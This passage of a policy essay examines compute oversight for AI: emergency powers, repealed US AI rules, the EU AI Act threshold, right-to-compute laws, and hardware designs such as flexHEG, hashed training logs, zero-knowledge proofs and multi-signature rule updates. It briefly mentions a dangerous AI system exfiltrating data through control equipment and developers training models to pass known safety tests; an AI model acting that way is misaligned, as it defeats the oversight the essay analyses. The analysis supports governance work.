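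These numbers make the problem look worse than it is, because 72 of the 79 emergencies were mainly for imposing economic sanctions, which governments often intend to keep for years. The other seven are more varied.

| Emergency | Declared | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Cuban attacks on civilian aircraft | March 1996 | In force in June 2026 |
| Attacks of 11 September | September 2001 | In force in June 2026 |
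| Hurricane Katrina | September 2005 | Revoked within two months |
| Swine flu | October 2009 | Never renewed |
| Southern border | February 2019 | Ended in January 2021; declared again in January 2025 |
| Covid-19 | March 2020 | Ended by Congress in April 2023 |
| Russian ships, after the invasion of Ukraine | April 2022 | In force in June 2026 |

The hurricane and the two epidemics passed, and the emergencies declared over them ended. Presidents keep renewing the emergencies over terrorism and hostile governments, threats with no obvious end date. The danger from advanced AI would have no obvious end date either, so presidents would probably keep renewing an AI emergency too.

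Presidents also use old emergency declarations for new purposes. President George W. Bush used the declaration of September 2001 to call up reservists for the war in Iraq, and in 2017 Trump used it to address a shortage of Air Force pilots. Similarly, the legal basis for the government's first attempt at identity checks for cloud computing goes back to an emergency declared in April 2015 to freeze the property of foreign hackers. Later presidents extended that emergency by orders in 2021 and 2023.

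Export controls are the basis of the Chip Security Act. The older statute behind them expired several times, and presidents kept its rules in force by declaring emergencies, as Congress had expected. The most recent of these emergencies dates from August 2001. Trump renewed it in August 2025, seven years after Congress passed a permanent replacement for the statute. A sunset clause on chip controls might therefore achieve little unless the law also barred the president from continuing them under emergency powers.

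In 2024 Goitein nevertheless described presidents as fairly restrained. They had left nearly 70 per cent of the powers that an emergency gives them unused, and except to impose sanctions they had rarely declared emergencies just for convenience. From 1981 until January 2025 presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term, according to an analysis in The Spokesman-Review. The Brennan Center lists eleven in the first 17 months of Trump's second term, which shows that restraint can disappear with one election when it depends on custom.

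Courts have corrected some abuses, but slowly. Trump declared an emergency over trade deficits in April 2025 and used it to impose tariffs on most of the world. The Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law did not allow tariffs, and Trump ended them in February 2026, more than ten months after the declaration, but he renewed the emergency in March. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* (2026) argues that presidents lose little by trying, because a declaration takes effect at once while courts take months. The foundation, a conservative advocacy group, and Goitein both want emergencies to end after 30 days unless Congress approves them. Bills to that effect passed committees in both houses in 2024 with one vote against, but by May 2026 nobody had reintroduced them.

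### The dispute over the ratchet effect

The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grew in the twentieth century mainly through crises. In a war or depression, the public demands action and the government takes new powers. Afterwards it gives up only some of them, so each crisis starts with a larger government than the last. Higgs called this the ratchet effect. For example, if an agency watched 10 companies before a crisis, 100 at its height and 40 afterwards, it would have kept a third of the increase.

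Higgs argued that the asymmetry arises because a crisis creates agencies and contractors with an interest in continuing, and accustoms citizens to controls they would once have refused. Both resemble the mechanisms Volokh later described. Hall and Yonk, who introduce a symposium on the book, admire it but think scholars have left many of its implications unexplored.

The law professors Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, doubt that such a ratchet exists in civil liberties. They ask what would stop the voters and legislators who tightened the rules from loosening them once the fear had passed. If every war had permanently reduced freedom, Americans should have had far less of it in 2003 than in 1800, but on most measures they had more. They also question whether a lasting change is always bad. A government may learn from a crisis that its earlier powers were too weak,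 in which case keeping some of the new ones is sensible.

Vermeule makes a related argument about laws passed after terrorist attacks. Fear and haste may lead legislators to give the executive too much power, but other pressures can lead them to give too little, and Vermeule sees no systematic tendency in either direction.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Higgs mainly studied the size of government and its control over the economy, while Posner and Vermeule wrote about constitutional rights. Sanctions and export controls fit Higgs's account well, because permanent offices run them and most of the people they burden are foreigners who cannot vote. Section 215 fits Posner and Vermeule better. It affected nearly every American with a phone, and once the public knew about it, Congress cut it back and then let it expire. Location checks on exported chips resemble sanctions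 more than the collection of phone records in this respect, which is a reason to expect them to last.

### AI rules that disappeared

Compute oversight has already shrunk twice in the United States. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to report plans to train models with more than 10^26 operations, the results of their safety tests, and how they protected the finished models from theft. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and capacity. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry.

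Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, before the Commerce Department had finished its rule for quarterly reports. The reporting duty had existed for less than 15 months. Trump could end it on his own because it rested on an executive order.

The "diffusion" rule lasted an even shorter time. The Commerce Department issued it in January 2025, in the last week of Biden's presidency, to control where advanced AI chips went. It divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips fairly freely, while countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy almost none. Most other countries faced a national limit equivalent to about 50,000 advanced GPUs over three years, with exceptions for approved companies. The rule also restricted the export of the most powerful closed models. Nvidia and governments in the middle group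 objected strongly. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the department announced that it was rescinding it and would not enforce it.

Neither rule expanded as critics of light oversight fear. The diffusion rule was not light, but the reporting duty was, and it disappeared without leading to stricter rules. In both cases the companies affected were rich and well organised, and the incoming administration had promised to deregulate AI. But the same administration later used supply-chain law against Anthropic and restricted the overseas rental of chips, so its retreat from regulation was only partial.

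Discussions of function creep rarely mention measures that ended. Many books cover the Patriot Act, but a reporting duty that lasted 15 months leaves little to write about. Famous examples of surveillance are therefore mostly systems that grew, because growth made them famous. The Brennan Center's list is a fairer sample because it includes every declared emergency, however obscure. By Goitein's count, 36 of 79 had ended by 2024.

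The possibility of repeal also makes the insurance less valuable. If a government has a 15 per cent chance of abolishing its oversight system each year, the chance that the system survives for five years is 0.85^5, or about 44 per cent. For an emergency five years away, the illustrative gain from preparing would then fall from 1.2 per cent of the potential loss to about 0.5 per cent. Supporters who worry only about whether a system can expand fast enough may be overlooking the more likely failure, which is that the system will have been abolished before the emergency.

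### The EU's adjustable threshold

The European Union's AI Act is a permanent law with an adjustable reporting threshold. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware.

The Commission does this through a delegated act, a regulation that it adopts under authority the EU's legislators have lent it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The change takes effect unless a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority of governments votes to block it, so a change that few people notice will pass.

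The Commission's authority also has a sunset clause, but a weak one. It lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects, whereas American surveillance law expires unless legislators renew it. However, either the Parliament or the Council can revoke the Commission's authority at any time.

In late 2026 the threshold is still 10^25 operations. The Commission could raise it, as developers would like once ordinary models begin to exceed it, or lower it to keep up with more efficient training. In an urgent case, it can act more quickly by designating a single model below the threshold, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. It can also influence who falls under the Act's lighter duties by issuing guidelines, which don't need the Parliament's approval. The July 2025 guidelines treat 10^23 operations as a sign that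 a model is "general-purpose", though the EU's courts make the final decision on how to interpret the Act.

This arrangement limits expansion better than the Chip Security Act does. The Commission can change which developers the rules cover by moving the threshold, but without new legislation it cannot give itself new powers over them or use their reports for unrelated purposes. The American bill lets the Secretary choose the method of control, which determines how intrusive the system is.

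### Rights to compute

Some American legislators want to give people a right to computing. Montana passed the first such state law, the *Right to Compute Act* (Montana Legislature, 2025). If a government action restricts the private ownership or use of "computational resources" for lawful purposes, and so infringes the rights to property and free expression, it must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. American courts apply a similar test, known as strict scrutiny, to laws that burden fundamental rights, and governments often fail it.

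The definition of computational resources includes hardware, software, algorithms, sensors, networks and cryptography, so it covers a home computer as well as an AI data centre. A company or citizen can enforce the Montana test in court, unlike the kill-switch clause in the Chip Security Act, which forbids nothing.

The law would do little against the oversight that worries critics most. It applies to state and local government but not to federal law, and it covers only actions that "restrict" computing. A state could argue that requiring developers to report a large training run, or to answer a location check, does not restrict computing. The law might then allow light monitoring and apply only when officials tried to use it to control computing. That is arguably where a limit should apply, although it would disappoint anyone who fears the register itself.

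The act leaves some room for emergencies, since preventing a catastrophe would surely count as a compelling interest. The state would still have to show that its action was necessary and that no milder measure would work, which is difficult when the evidence is uncertain. Before passing the act, legislators also replaced a requirement for "shutdown capabilities" in AI-controlled critical infrastructure with a risk-management policy. The shutdown requirement was a safety measure that had little to do with surveillance.

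Other states have been slower. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* named New Hampshire, Ohio and South Dakota among those considering similar bills. The New Hampshire House passed one in March 2026 and sent it to a Senate committee, according to FastDemocracy's *relative to the right to compute* (2025). Two months earlier, the House had killed a stronger proposal to put the right into the state constitution, according to LegiScan's *NH CACR6* (2025). An ordinary statute is weaker because a later legislature can repeal it by majority vote, perhaps during the very crisis in which people wanted its protection.

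Supporters make an economic case as well as a civil liberties one. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* argues that such laws would attract data centres, jobs and investment by promising stable rules. That argument may help the bills pass, but it also suggests that large companies would be among the first to use the new right in court.

### A judge before a model is blocked

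On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would let the government block an AI model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Anthropic's draft covers models rather than chips, but a legislature could apply the same test to an order tightening compute oversight.

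The word "catastrophic" would do much to prevent abuse, because no honest judge would accept inconvenience to the government as a catastrophe. The Pentagon could hardly have met this standard in its contract dispute with Anthropic. The test is also much stronger than the yearly approval of procedures under Section 702, because a judge would examine one model at a time and the developer could contest the evidence.

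"Imminent" is harder to defend. Officials might have about half a year before downloadable models have the same hacking abilities as a closed one, and a judge might reasonably say that a harm six months away is not imminent. If the government had to wait until two months before the expected release, a three-month update cycle would be too slow. A test based on how soon the government must act, instead of how soon the harm will occur, would avoid this problem but give officials more room to exaggerate.

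Court review need not cause much delay in an emergency. FISA lets the attorney general begin urgent surveillance immediately, as long as the government applies to the court within seven days. If the court refuses, the surveillance must stop, and the government generally cannot use what it has collected as evidence. A similar rule for AI would let officials pause a model first and justify the decision to a court within a week. An unscrupulous government could then stop a company for a week without a judge's consent, but not for the five months that Anthropic waited for its ruling in San Francisco.

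## Technical limits on what the system can see

A court can stop officials from using information, but often only after they have collected it. Some engineers want hardware that would prevent officials from collecting it at all, whatever a later government decided. *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025), a talk by the computer scientist who conceived the device, states this aim most strictly. It requires that a flexHEG never become a tool for covertly watching its owner, "regardless of any future updates to its firmware". The owner would control who can read or alter the data on a chip, and the authorities would control only which computations the chip may run.

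In the original plan, the authorities would not even have known who owned each device or where it was. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, concluded that the first devices probably could not offer this much privacy. Nobody could be sure that new devices were tamper-proof, so inspectors would have to visit some of them, which would require a register of owners and locations. More modest designs can still keep a good deal of information private.

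| Design | What goes in | What comes out | What it guarantees | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashed training log | Snapshots of a model during training | Hashes, until the owner opens the records | The owner cannot secretly replace the records later | The logging firmware and the list of chips |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A private model and a question about it | The answer and a proof | The answer is correct, and the proof reveals nothing else | The cryptography, the software and whoever chose the question |
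| One-way link | Rules and updates | Nothing | No data can leave by that link | That the data has no other way out |
| Location check by broadcast | Signed satellite signals | Nothing, or "in a permitted area" | The device can find its position without revealing it | The broadcaster and the receiving equipment |
| Exemption for small clusters | The size of the cluster | At most, "this cluster is small" | No further questions below a set size | Whoever sets the size |

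### Hashed training logs

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) described how inspectors could check large training runs without seeing the model or its data. (Chinchilla was a language model of the time.) While a model trains, each chip holds some of its weights, the numbers the model learns. At random moments, the chip's firmware would pause the work, copy these numbers to the owner's storage and record a hash of them. The owner would also keep a transcript of the run, containing the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model, but give inspectors only hashes of it.

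A hash reveals almost nothing about a large file, but it commits the owner to that file. If inspectors ask about a snapshot, the owner has to produce data with exactly the same hash. The owner would do this on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster would repeat a few short stretches of the training to test whether the transcript is genuine, then run programs that check whether the training followed the rules. The inspectors would take away only the result.

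Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and secretly uses 4,030 of them for a year to train a model with 1.27 × 10^26 operations. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip in that run has a 95 per cent chance of holding one from the past month. Inspecting one randomly chosen chip would therefore have a 3.8 per cent chance of finding evidence (0.0403 × 0.95). Sixty such inspections a year would have about a 90 per cent chance of catching the run (1 − (1 − 0.038)^60 ≈ 0.90).

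A training run the size of GPT-3's, a 2020 model that took about 3 × 10^23 operations, could fit on ten of those chips. Catching it would take 24,300 inspections a year. As better algorithms push the compute threshold down, inspectors would have to examine far more machines for the same assurance.

The method also covers more runs than its purpose suggests. Inspectors cannot tell from one snapshot whether it came from a large or small run, so the owner has to supply hashed transcripts for every run on the sampled chips. Shavit had no reliable test for whether a transcript is genuine and left this as an open problem.

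Two years later, Petrie and Aarne suggested storing such logs on site, like an aircraft's black box, and opening them only after an incident. They also suggested that regulators could improve their software for recognising forbidden work and then run it on old logs. This would help catch past violations, but it also means that regulators could later use the logs for purposes other than the one they were kept for. A hash hides a log only until someone can force the owner to reveal it. Requiring owners to delete logs would be a firmer limit, because no later law could make them hand over a log that no longer exists. Shavit's inspectors want to know about the past few months, so they would lose little if owners deleted anything older.

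### What it costs to prove one fact

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The owner of a model first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights like a hash does. The owner's computer then rewrites the calculation as a huge set of equations and answers random challenges about them, which someone who had cheated would almost certainly fail. Unlike attestation, this does not depend on a secret key inside a chip, so nobody has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

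Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one is slow. In 2025 IFP called such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites an older system that needed almost 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words).

The cost of proofs about running a model has since fallen quickly. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved the computation of 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens and cost 6.4 cents. Sable does not hide the weights and would leak those of a closed model after about 20,000 proofs, so it suits models that are already public.

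Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does hide the weights. It handles a model with about 400 billion weights at around 111 tokens a second on one H100, but by default each proof confirms only one next token. Both systems work on a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers. Sable's version chooses the same next token as the original about 86 per cent of the time. A company that wanted to prove what it had told its customers would have to use the whole-number version to answer them.

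*TensorCommitments* (2026) describes a lighter check, in which the computer produces a short fingerprint of each answer's computation. For a model with 13 billion weights, this added about 1 per cent to the running time.

Training is much harder to prove. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a limited kind of fine-tuning, which adjusts a small addition to an existing model, takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a shorter time of about 17 seconds a step. At that speed, a proof of 10,000 steps would take 47 hours to produce, and a laptop could check it in about an eighth of a second.

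Proving a full training run cryptographically is still impractical. If proving an eleven-week run of 10^26 operations took a thousand times as long as the run, the same chips would need about 200 years. Cryptography can show which model gave an answer, but most proposals for compute oversight need a way to show that a developer stayed below a compute threshold, which cryptography cannot yet provide.

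A proof about one computation also doesn't show what the owner's other chips were doing. Petrie and colleagues would address this through "compute accounting", in which each flexHEG device would issue a signed receipt for its work and other devices would add up the receipts. If the reported jobs used a data centre's whole capacity, none would be left for a hidden training run. An outsider might see only the final statement that no run had exceeded 10^26 operations.

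These receipts take less computation than zero-knowledge proofs, but people have to trust the hardware that issues them. They also work only for claims that a program can check. If the claim is that a model is "safe", a human inspector may have to read the detailed receipts, which would remove much of the privacy.

Only parts of this hardware existed in 2025. Petrie and Aarne describe an early version of Nvidia's confidential computing, which encrypts data in use and attests to the software on a machine. That version worked only within a single server. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were using similar features to create credible records of training. A flexHEG prototype measured a chip's power consumption, which can help identify the kind of work the chip is doing.

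### Links and location checks that send nothing out

Dalrymple also requires that a flexHEG's main functions work behind a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. In a typical diode, a light source at one end of an optical fibre shines on a detector at the other, with no return path. Rules and updates can come in, but no update can turn the detector into a transmitter. The diode therefore meets the condition about future updates in a way that a restriction written into firmware cannot. It also prevents a dangerous AI system from sending data out through the equipment meant to control it.

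Power stations and armed forces already use data diodes, but most AI data centres serve customers over the internet, so data has to leave them. In the flexHEG design, the supervising processor sits between the AI chip and the rest of the world and handles the chip's ordinary traffic. Even if its rules arrived through a diode, altered firmware might still send information out with that traffic. Owners of connected machines would have to rely on outside experts to examine the design and the code, which is why Petrie and Aarne want to make them public. The diode's stronger guarantee applies mainly to isolated machines, such as those in military or high-risk research facilities.

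A chip can also find its own position without sending anything. Ping-based location checks need a reply from the chip, but Dalrymple proposes using satellites that constantly broadcast cryptographically signed signals. An antenna would pass these through a diode to the device, which would calculate its position from their arrival times. Part of this system is already in orbit. Europe's Galileo navigation satellites have offered signed messages as a regular service since 2025.

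Such a check keeps the location private, so the authorities learn nothing they can act on. If a smuggled chip detects that it is in the wrong country, it has to shut down automatically, or the check achieves nothing. The most private location check therefore requires a power to halt computations, which light oversight does not have.

Petrie and colleagues describe a compromise in which the device measures its own distance from a landmark server, possibly without identifying itself. The owner could then give the authorities a signed statement that the device was in a permitted area, without revealing its exact position. This seems the better choice for a system that is only meant to catch smugglers, because it reveals only that one fact and gives nobody a way to switch the device off.

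### Leaving small users out

A simpler way to protect people's privacy is not to monitor their machines. Shavit confined the scheme to data-centre chips because policing citizens' personal computers "would be highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". An exemption is strongest when the machine was built without the necessary hardware, since no update can add a supervising processor to a laptop.

Small clusters of data-centre chips are harder to exempt, because the same chips could be part of a large cluster. Petrie and colleagues suggest that flexHEG devices could confirm how many chips are connected and how fast data can pass between them and the outside world. An owner who proved that a cluster was small and had a slow outside connection would not have to say what it was computing.

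The protection then depends on the permitted size. At the 30 per cent efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assume, 100 H100s could perform about 9 × 10^23 operations in a year, less than 1 per cent of a 10^26 threshold. But if the threshold fell sixfold each year to keep up with better algorithms, after about two and a half years the cluster could reach it with a year of computing. Officials would then have to shrink the exemption or let some models above the threshold go unmonitored.

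Petrie and colleagues offer a sensible lower limit for monitoring, which is the amount of compute that malicious users could obtain outside the system anyway. Watching clusters below that size would intrude on many people and prevent little harm. For education and small-scale research, Shavit suggests the possibility of selling chips whose connections are too limited for large training runs. A future official could change a threshold in a regulation much more easily than the wiring of chips already in use.

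### Who chooses the question

For machines that are not exempt, cryptography can hide everything except the answer to a question, but it does not limit what someone may ask. Apple ran into this problem in August 2021, when it announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse in photos on its customers' phones. The plan relied on a special kind of hash that stays the same if someone resizes a picture or edits it slightly. It had four steps:

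1. Apple would collect hashes of abuse images that at least two child-protection organisations, in different jurisdictions, had on their lists. It would store these on its phones in a form that customers could not read.
2. When a customer uploaded a photo to iCloud, Apple's online storage service, the phone would compare the photo's hash with the list and attach an encrypted result.
3. Apple would be able to decrypt the matches only after an account had about 30 of them.
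4. A reviewer would look at the matching pictures and report real cases to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American organisation.

Under its photo-scanning plan, Apple would have learned nothing about the photos of someone with no matches. *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless argued that the plan would create a tool for mass surveillance. The software could search for political images if someone added them to the list of images to match, and customers could not read the list to find out. Apple had chosen to check only photos being uploaded to iCloud, but a government could press it to search everything on the phone.

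Apple promised to refuse such demands. It also planned to publish a hash of the encrypted list, so customers could confirm that they all had the same list. The hash would have exposed a special list for one dissident's phone, but not an improper entry on everyone's list. Apple postponed the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022. The following year it explained that scanning for one type of content could start a "slippery slope of unintended consequences".

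In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) proposed three ways for the public to check a secret list of banned pictures. Independent groups could certify that they had approved the list. The operator could prove that a lawful picture, such as a famous photograph of a protest, was not on it. Customers would also eventually learn if a false match had exposed their photos. These checks would make abuse harder, but a government could put pressure on the certifying groups, and the operator would prove a picture's absence only if someone thought to ask about it. Scheffler and colleagues accept that technology alone cannot resolve the dispute.

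Compute oversight has an advantage here because many of its checks can be public. Apple had to keep its list secret so that offenders could not test their own pictures against it, but a regulator can openly check whether a training run exceeded 10^26 operations. Safety tests are the exception, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass them. Petrie and colleagues therefore want flexHEG devices to run tests whose contents the developer cannot see. Like Apple's customers, the developer would know that a test was taking place but not what it covered.

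Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, describe a method that reduces the need for this secrecy. The developer and the auditor agree on how to score the model, and the developer publishes a commitment to the weights. The auditor then chooses the test questions and sends them to the developer, who proves the model's score without revealing the weights. The developer sees the questions too late to train for them. In measurements of the main operations, the proof took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and a test of 512 tokens. An auditor would need new questions each time, which is a small burden compared with keeping a list secret.

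Letting the developer see an auditor's questions does not limit what the auditor can ask about. With the method of Liang and colleagues, an auditor could test how a model responds to dangerous requests or whether it performs worse for one group of people. The auditor could also measure how well the model predicts a particular text, because an unusually good prediction suggests that the developer trained on it. One official might use this calculation to look for stolen medical records, and another might use the same calculation to look for banned political writing. A published list of permitted questions and a rule about who may change it would separate the two cases.

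### Can owners refuse to answer?

Aarne and Petrie rely on a different safeguard, the user's freedom to refuse. Petrie and colleagues claim, more carefully, that a government might compel an answer but the device itself almost never would. The freedom to refuse protects people against secret surveillance, because officials would have to ask, but it is much weaker against open pressure.

Refusing to prove compliance can make a data centre look guilty, even if no law forbids refusing. Suppose that 5 of 100 data centres are breaking the rules. If 90 of the 95 honest ones prove that they are complying and 5 refuse on principle, 10 centres have given no proof, and half of them are guilty. Refusing therefore raises a centre's apparent chance of guilt from 5 to 50 per cent. If proofs were expensive and only 45 honest centres provided them, it would rise only to about 9 per cent. Cheaper and more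 private proofs make it harder to refuse without suspicion, because honest owners have fewer reasons to do so.

Supporters of verification count on this pressure. Shavit writes that refusing to cooperate would be "an indication of guilt", as in a financial audit. The punishments Aarne and Petrie have in mind include sanctions and a halt to further chip sales, so an owner who depends on those sales is only technically free to refuse.

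The law can preserve some of that choice by letting a judge review a demand before anyone is punished for refusing it. A Los Angeles ordinance made it a crime for hotel owners to refuse to show police their guest registers. In 2015 the US Supreme Court struck it down because the owners had no opportunity to challenge a demand first. The same principle could help data centre owners. But the Court allows inspections more freely in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and the sale of firearms, and a government could argue that AI is one of them. American companies also have no constitutional privilege against incriminating themselves, so they would have to answer a demand once a judge had approved it.

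Dalrymple requires that a device's owner be able to trust it, but many users of AI chips rent them, so the person who can refuse a request for information may not be the one whose work is at stake. If officials asked a cloud company what a customer had been training, the company might answer without telling the customer, as phone companies handed over call records under Section 215. Engineers could prevent this by designing devices to release a proof about a job only with a key held by the customer who ran it. A legislature could still penalise customers for withholding the key, but the customers would at least know about the request.

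## Technical limits on what the system can order

One-way links and cryptographic proofs limit what officials can learn about the owner of a flexHEG device, but they don't prevent officials from sending the device a stricter rule that blocks the owner's work. Any technical limit on that power has to be built into how the device accepts new rules.

### How a new rule reaches a chip

Phones and other consumer devices already accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Petrie and Aarne would adapt this method by replacing the manufacturer with several approvers. In the version that Aarne and Petrie consider simple and probably workable, the approvers are major states or groups of states, and a rule change has six steps:

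1. The approvers negotiate a rule, such as a ban on training runs above 10^26 operations unless the model passes a safety test, and engineers write it as a program.
2. Each approver examines the program and, if it agrees, signs the program's hash with its own secret key.
3. The device's owner loads the program and the signatures, which can arrive by any route and don't require an internet connection.
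4. The device calculates the hash and checks each signature against the public keys that the manufacturer installed during assembly. It ignores unknown signers and counts each approver only once.
5. If there are enough valid signatures, the device installs the program and will not return to an older one.
6. A clock in the device counts down the program's life, perhaps three months. If the owner has loaded nothing newer by the end, the device either locks or falls back to its baseline ruleset, a fixed set of computations that it always allows.

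The program has to expire because owners control what reaches their machines. An owner who disliked a new rule could refuse to install it, and could also block a command to stop the chip. If the program has an expiry date, the chip stops unless it receives a new one. Petrie and colleagues call this the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch.

The approvers can therefore change the rules by signing or stop the chips by not signing. A cap on what they may sign limits only the first power. If every new program needs five signatures, any one approver can let the current program expire and demand concessions from the other four.

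To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let some of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the life of the current program without changing it. They see problems with any number of required signatures. If one signature is enough, an approver could agree to a stricter rule in public and secretly extend the old one for its own data centres. If there are three approvers and an extension needs two, any two could extort the third. It may be possible to keep the approvers' keys in devices that refuse to sign two conflicting programs, but Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

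Extensions could also make a strict rule hard to remove. Repealing a rule is a rule change, so it needs every approver's signature, but a majority can keep the rule in force by extending the program. An approver that benefited from an emergency restriction could refuse to sign its repeal, and the others could then end it only by letting the program expire, which would lock the chips. Designers could avoid this by using another of Petrie and Aarne's ideas, requiring different numbers of signatures for different kinds of update. For example, lowering a compute threshold might need five signatures and raising it only three.

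Dalrymple wants much faster updates, perhaps every ten minutes instead of every three months, so that governments can respond to an AI catastrophe in progress. But approvers would still need time to read and test a rule, so the extra speed would help mainly with rules they had agreed on in advance. Ten-minute updates would also leave owners and courts no time to object before a rule took effect. As a safeguard, Dalrymple would require the authorities to disclose their policies, apart from confidential material such as test questions, and would give them no secret way to shut down someone's work.

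### Unanimity or a majority

Aarne and Petrie favour unanimity among a small group of powerful states, because a rule then passes only if rival governments all believe the risk is real. They accept that the approver least worried about AI would decide how strict the rules could be, and that each extra approver would slow negotiations. Smaller states could share a single signature, which would give them a reason to join without adding many vetoes. A state that found a way around the rules could also block the fix by refusing to sign the update.

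In k-of-n voting, a rule needs signatures from k of the n approvers. Aarne and Petrie's main objection is that a majority could use the rules against a state that lacked the votes to block them. A device cannot check whether a rule is fair, so it would accept one that slowed a type of chip used mainly in one country. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto. But they also note that a large majority might need to restrain a state that was gaining too much power, and that states might accept this arrangement if they didn't know which of them would be restrained.

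An example shows how much the number of signatures matters. Suppose there are five approvers who decide independently. Each has a 10 per cent chance of signing an abusive rule and a 90 per cent chance of signing a justified one. If all five must sign, an abusive rule passes in 0.001 per cent of cases (0.1^5) and a justified one in 59 per cent (0.9^5). If any three are enough, the chance that a rule passes is:

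10p^3(1 − p)^2 + 5p^4(1 − p) + p^5

Here p is the chance that a single approver signs, and the three terms are the chances of getting exactly three, four and five signatures. Their sum, the chance of getting at least three signatures, is about 0.9 per cent for an abusive rule and 99.1 per cent for a justified one.

Unanimity almost eliminates abuse but blocks two in five justified rules. With ten approvers instead of five, it would block almost two in three. Under the majority rule, a single abusive proposal has a 0.9 per cent chance of passing, but a government that made one in every three-month cycle for ten years would have about a 29 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Requiring four signatures may be the best compromise in this example, since it lets through 0.05 per cent of abusive rules and 92 per cent of justified ones.

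These results depend on the approvers being independent, and real governments often aren't. Aarne and Petrie expect that a state with several votes would make its representatives vote as a bloc, and close allies might do the same. The table compares independent approvers with two other cases. In one, three of the five always vote together. In the other, all five vote together a fifth of the time, perhaps because of a shared panic or the same intelligence report. Each approver's chances of signing stay at 10 and 90 per cent.

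| Signatures needed | Independent approvers | Three always vote together | All five vote together a fifth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 0.9% of abusive rules pass, 99.1% of justified ones | 10% abusive, 90% justified | 2.7% abusive, 97.3% justified |
| Four of five | 0.05% abusive, 91.9% justified | 1.9% abusive, 89.1% justified | 2.0% abusive, 91.5% justified |
| Five of five | 0.001% abusive, 59.0% justified | 0.1% abusive, 72.9% justified | 2.0% abusive, 65.2% justified |

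If three of the five approvers always vote together, requiring three approvals protects people no better than a single approver would. Requiring unanimity still helps in that case, because the other two can refuse. It helps much less during a shared panic, when abusive rules pass about 2,000 times as often as with independent approvers. Unanimity is then only slightly safer than a majority, and it still blocks a third of justified rules.

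Differences in the approvers' interests and sources of information therefore matter more than the number of approvers. But governments that disagree about most things would probably also disagree about some justified rules, so the 90 per cent in the example may be too high for them.

The approvers may also be able to change the voting rule itself. Dalrymple wants this so that one or a few countries could start the system and others could join later without new hardware. Petrie and Aarne's design allows it too. But if three of five signatures were enough to change the list of approvers, three allies could remove the other two. Changing the list should therefore require at least as many signatures as the most dangerous rule the approvers could pass.

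### Limits on the rules themselves

A baseline ruleset would protect some computing no matter how the approvers voted. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. It could allow any computation on a small cluster with a slow outside connection, as well as tasks the authorities had already signed as safe, such as running a specific model with its safeguards in place. If they signed the most popular models, most of the chips used to answer users' queries could run without a licence, and only developers would need one.

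This would also make it less dangerous for an approver to withhold its signature, because a hospital could keep using an approved model while governments argued. Aarne and Petrie think it would make majority voting more acceptable to states without a veto, since those states could fall back on the baseline if they disliked a new rule. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

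Petrie and Aarne judge that a baseline ruleset would be "technically very challenging" in early devices, though engineers might add one later. To protect anyone, the baseline would have to be hard for officials to rewrite, so they also couldn't force owners to install a correction. If the authorities signed a model as safe and it later proved useful for making weapons, it would stay permitted. Petrie and Aarne add that the right level is hard to choose. A generous baseline leaves later rules little to control, while a very restrictive one is almost the same as having no baseline. Better algorithms make the choice harder, because a small cluster could train more capable models each year and officials could not reduce its exemption.

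A more ambitious design lets rules restrict future rules. Dalrymple requires that an update be able to "irreversibly restrict" later policies, so that governments can make believable promises never to limit certain kinds of computing. The original flexHEG plan would have used this to make devices reject any future rule that required them to report on their owners.

Petrie and colleagues concluded that such restrictions are "most likely not feasible", at least in early devices. Engineers would first need a precise language for writing rules, and then have to define ideas such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" in it. They would also need a permanent layer of firmware to check every update against those definitions, and nobody could correct a mistake in that layer.

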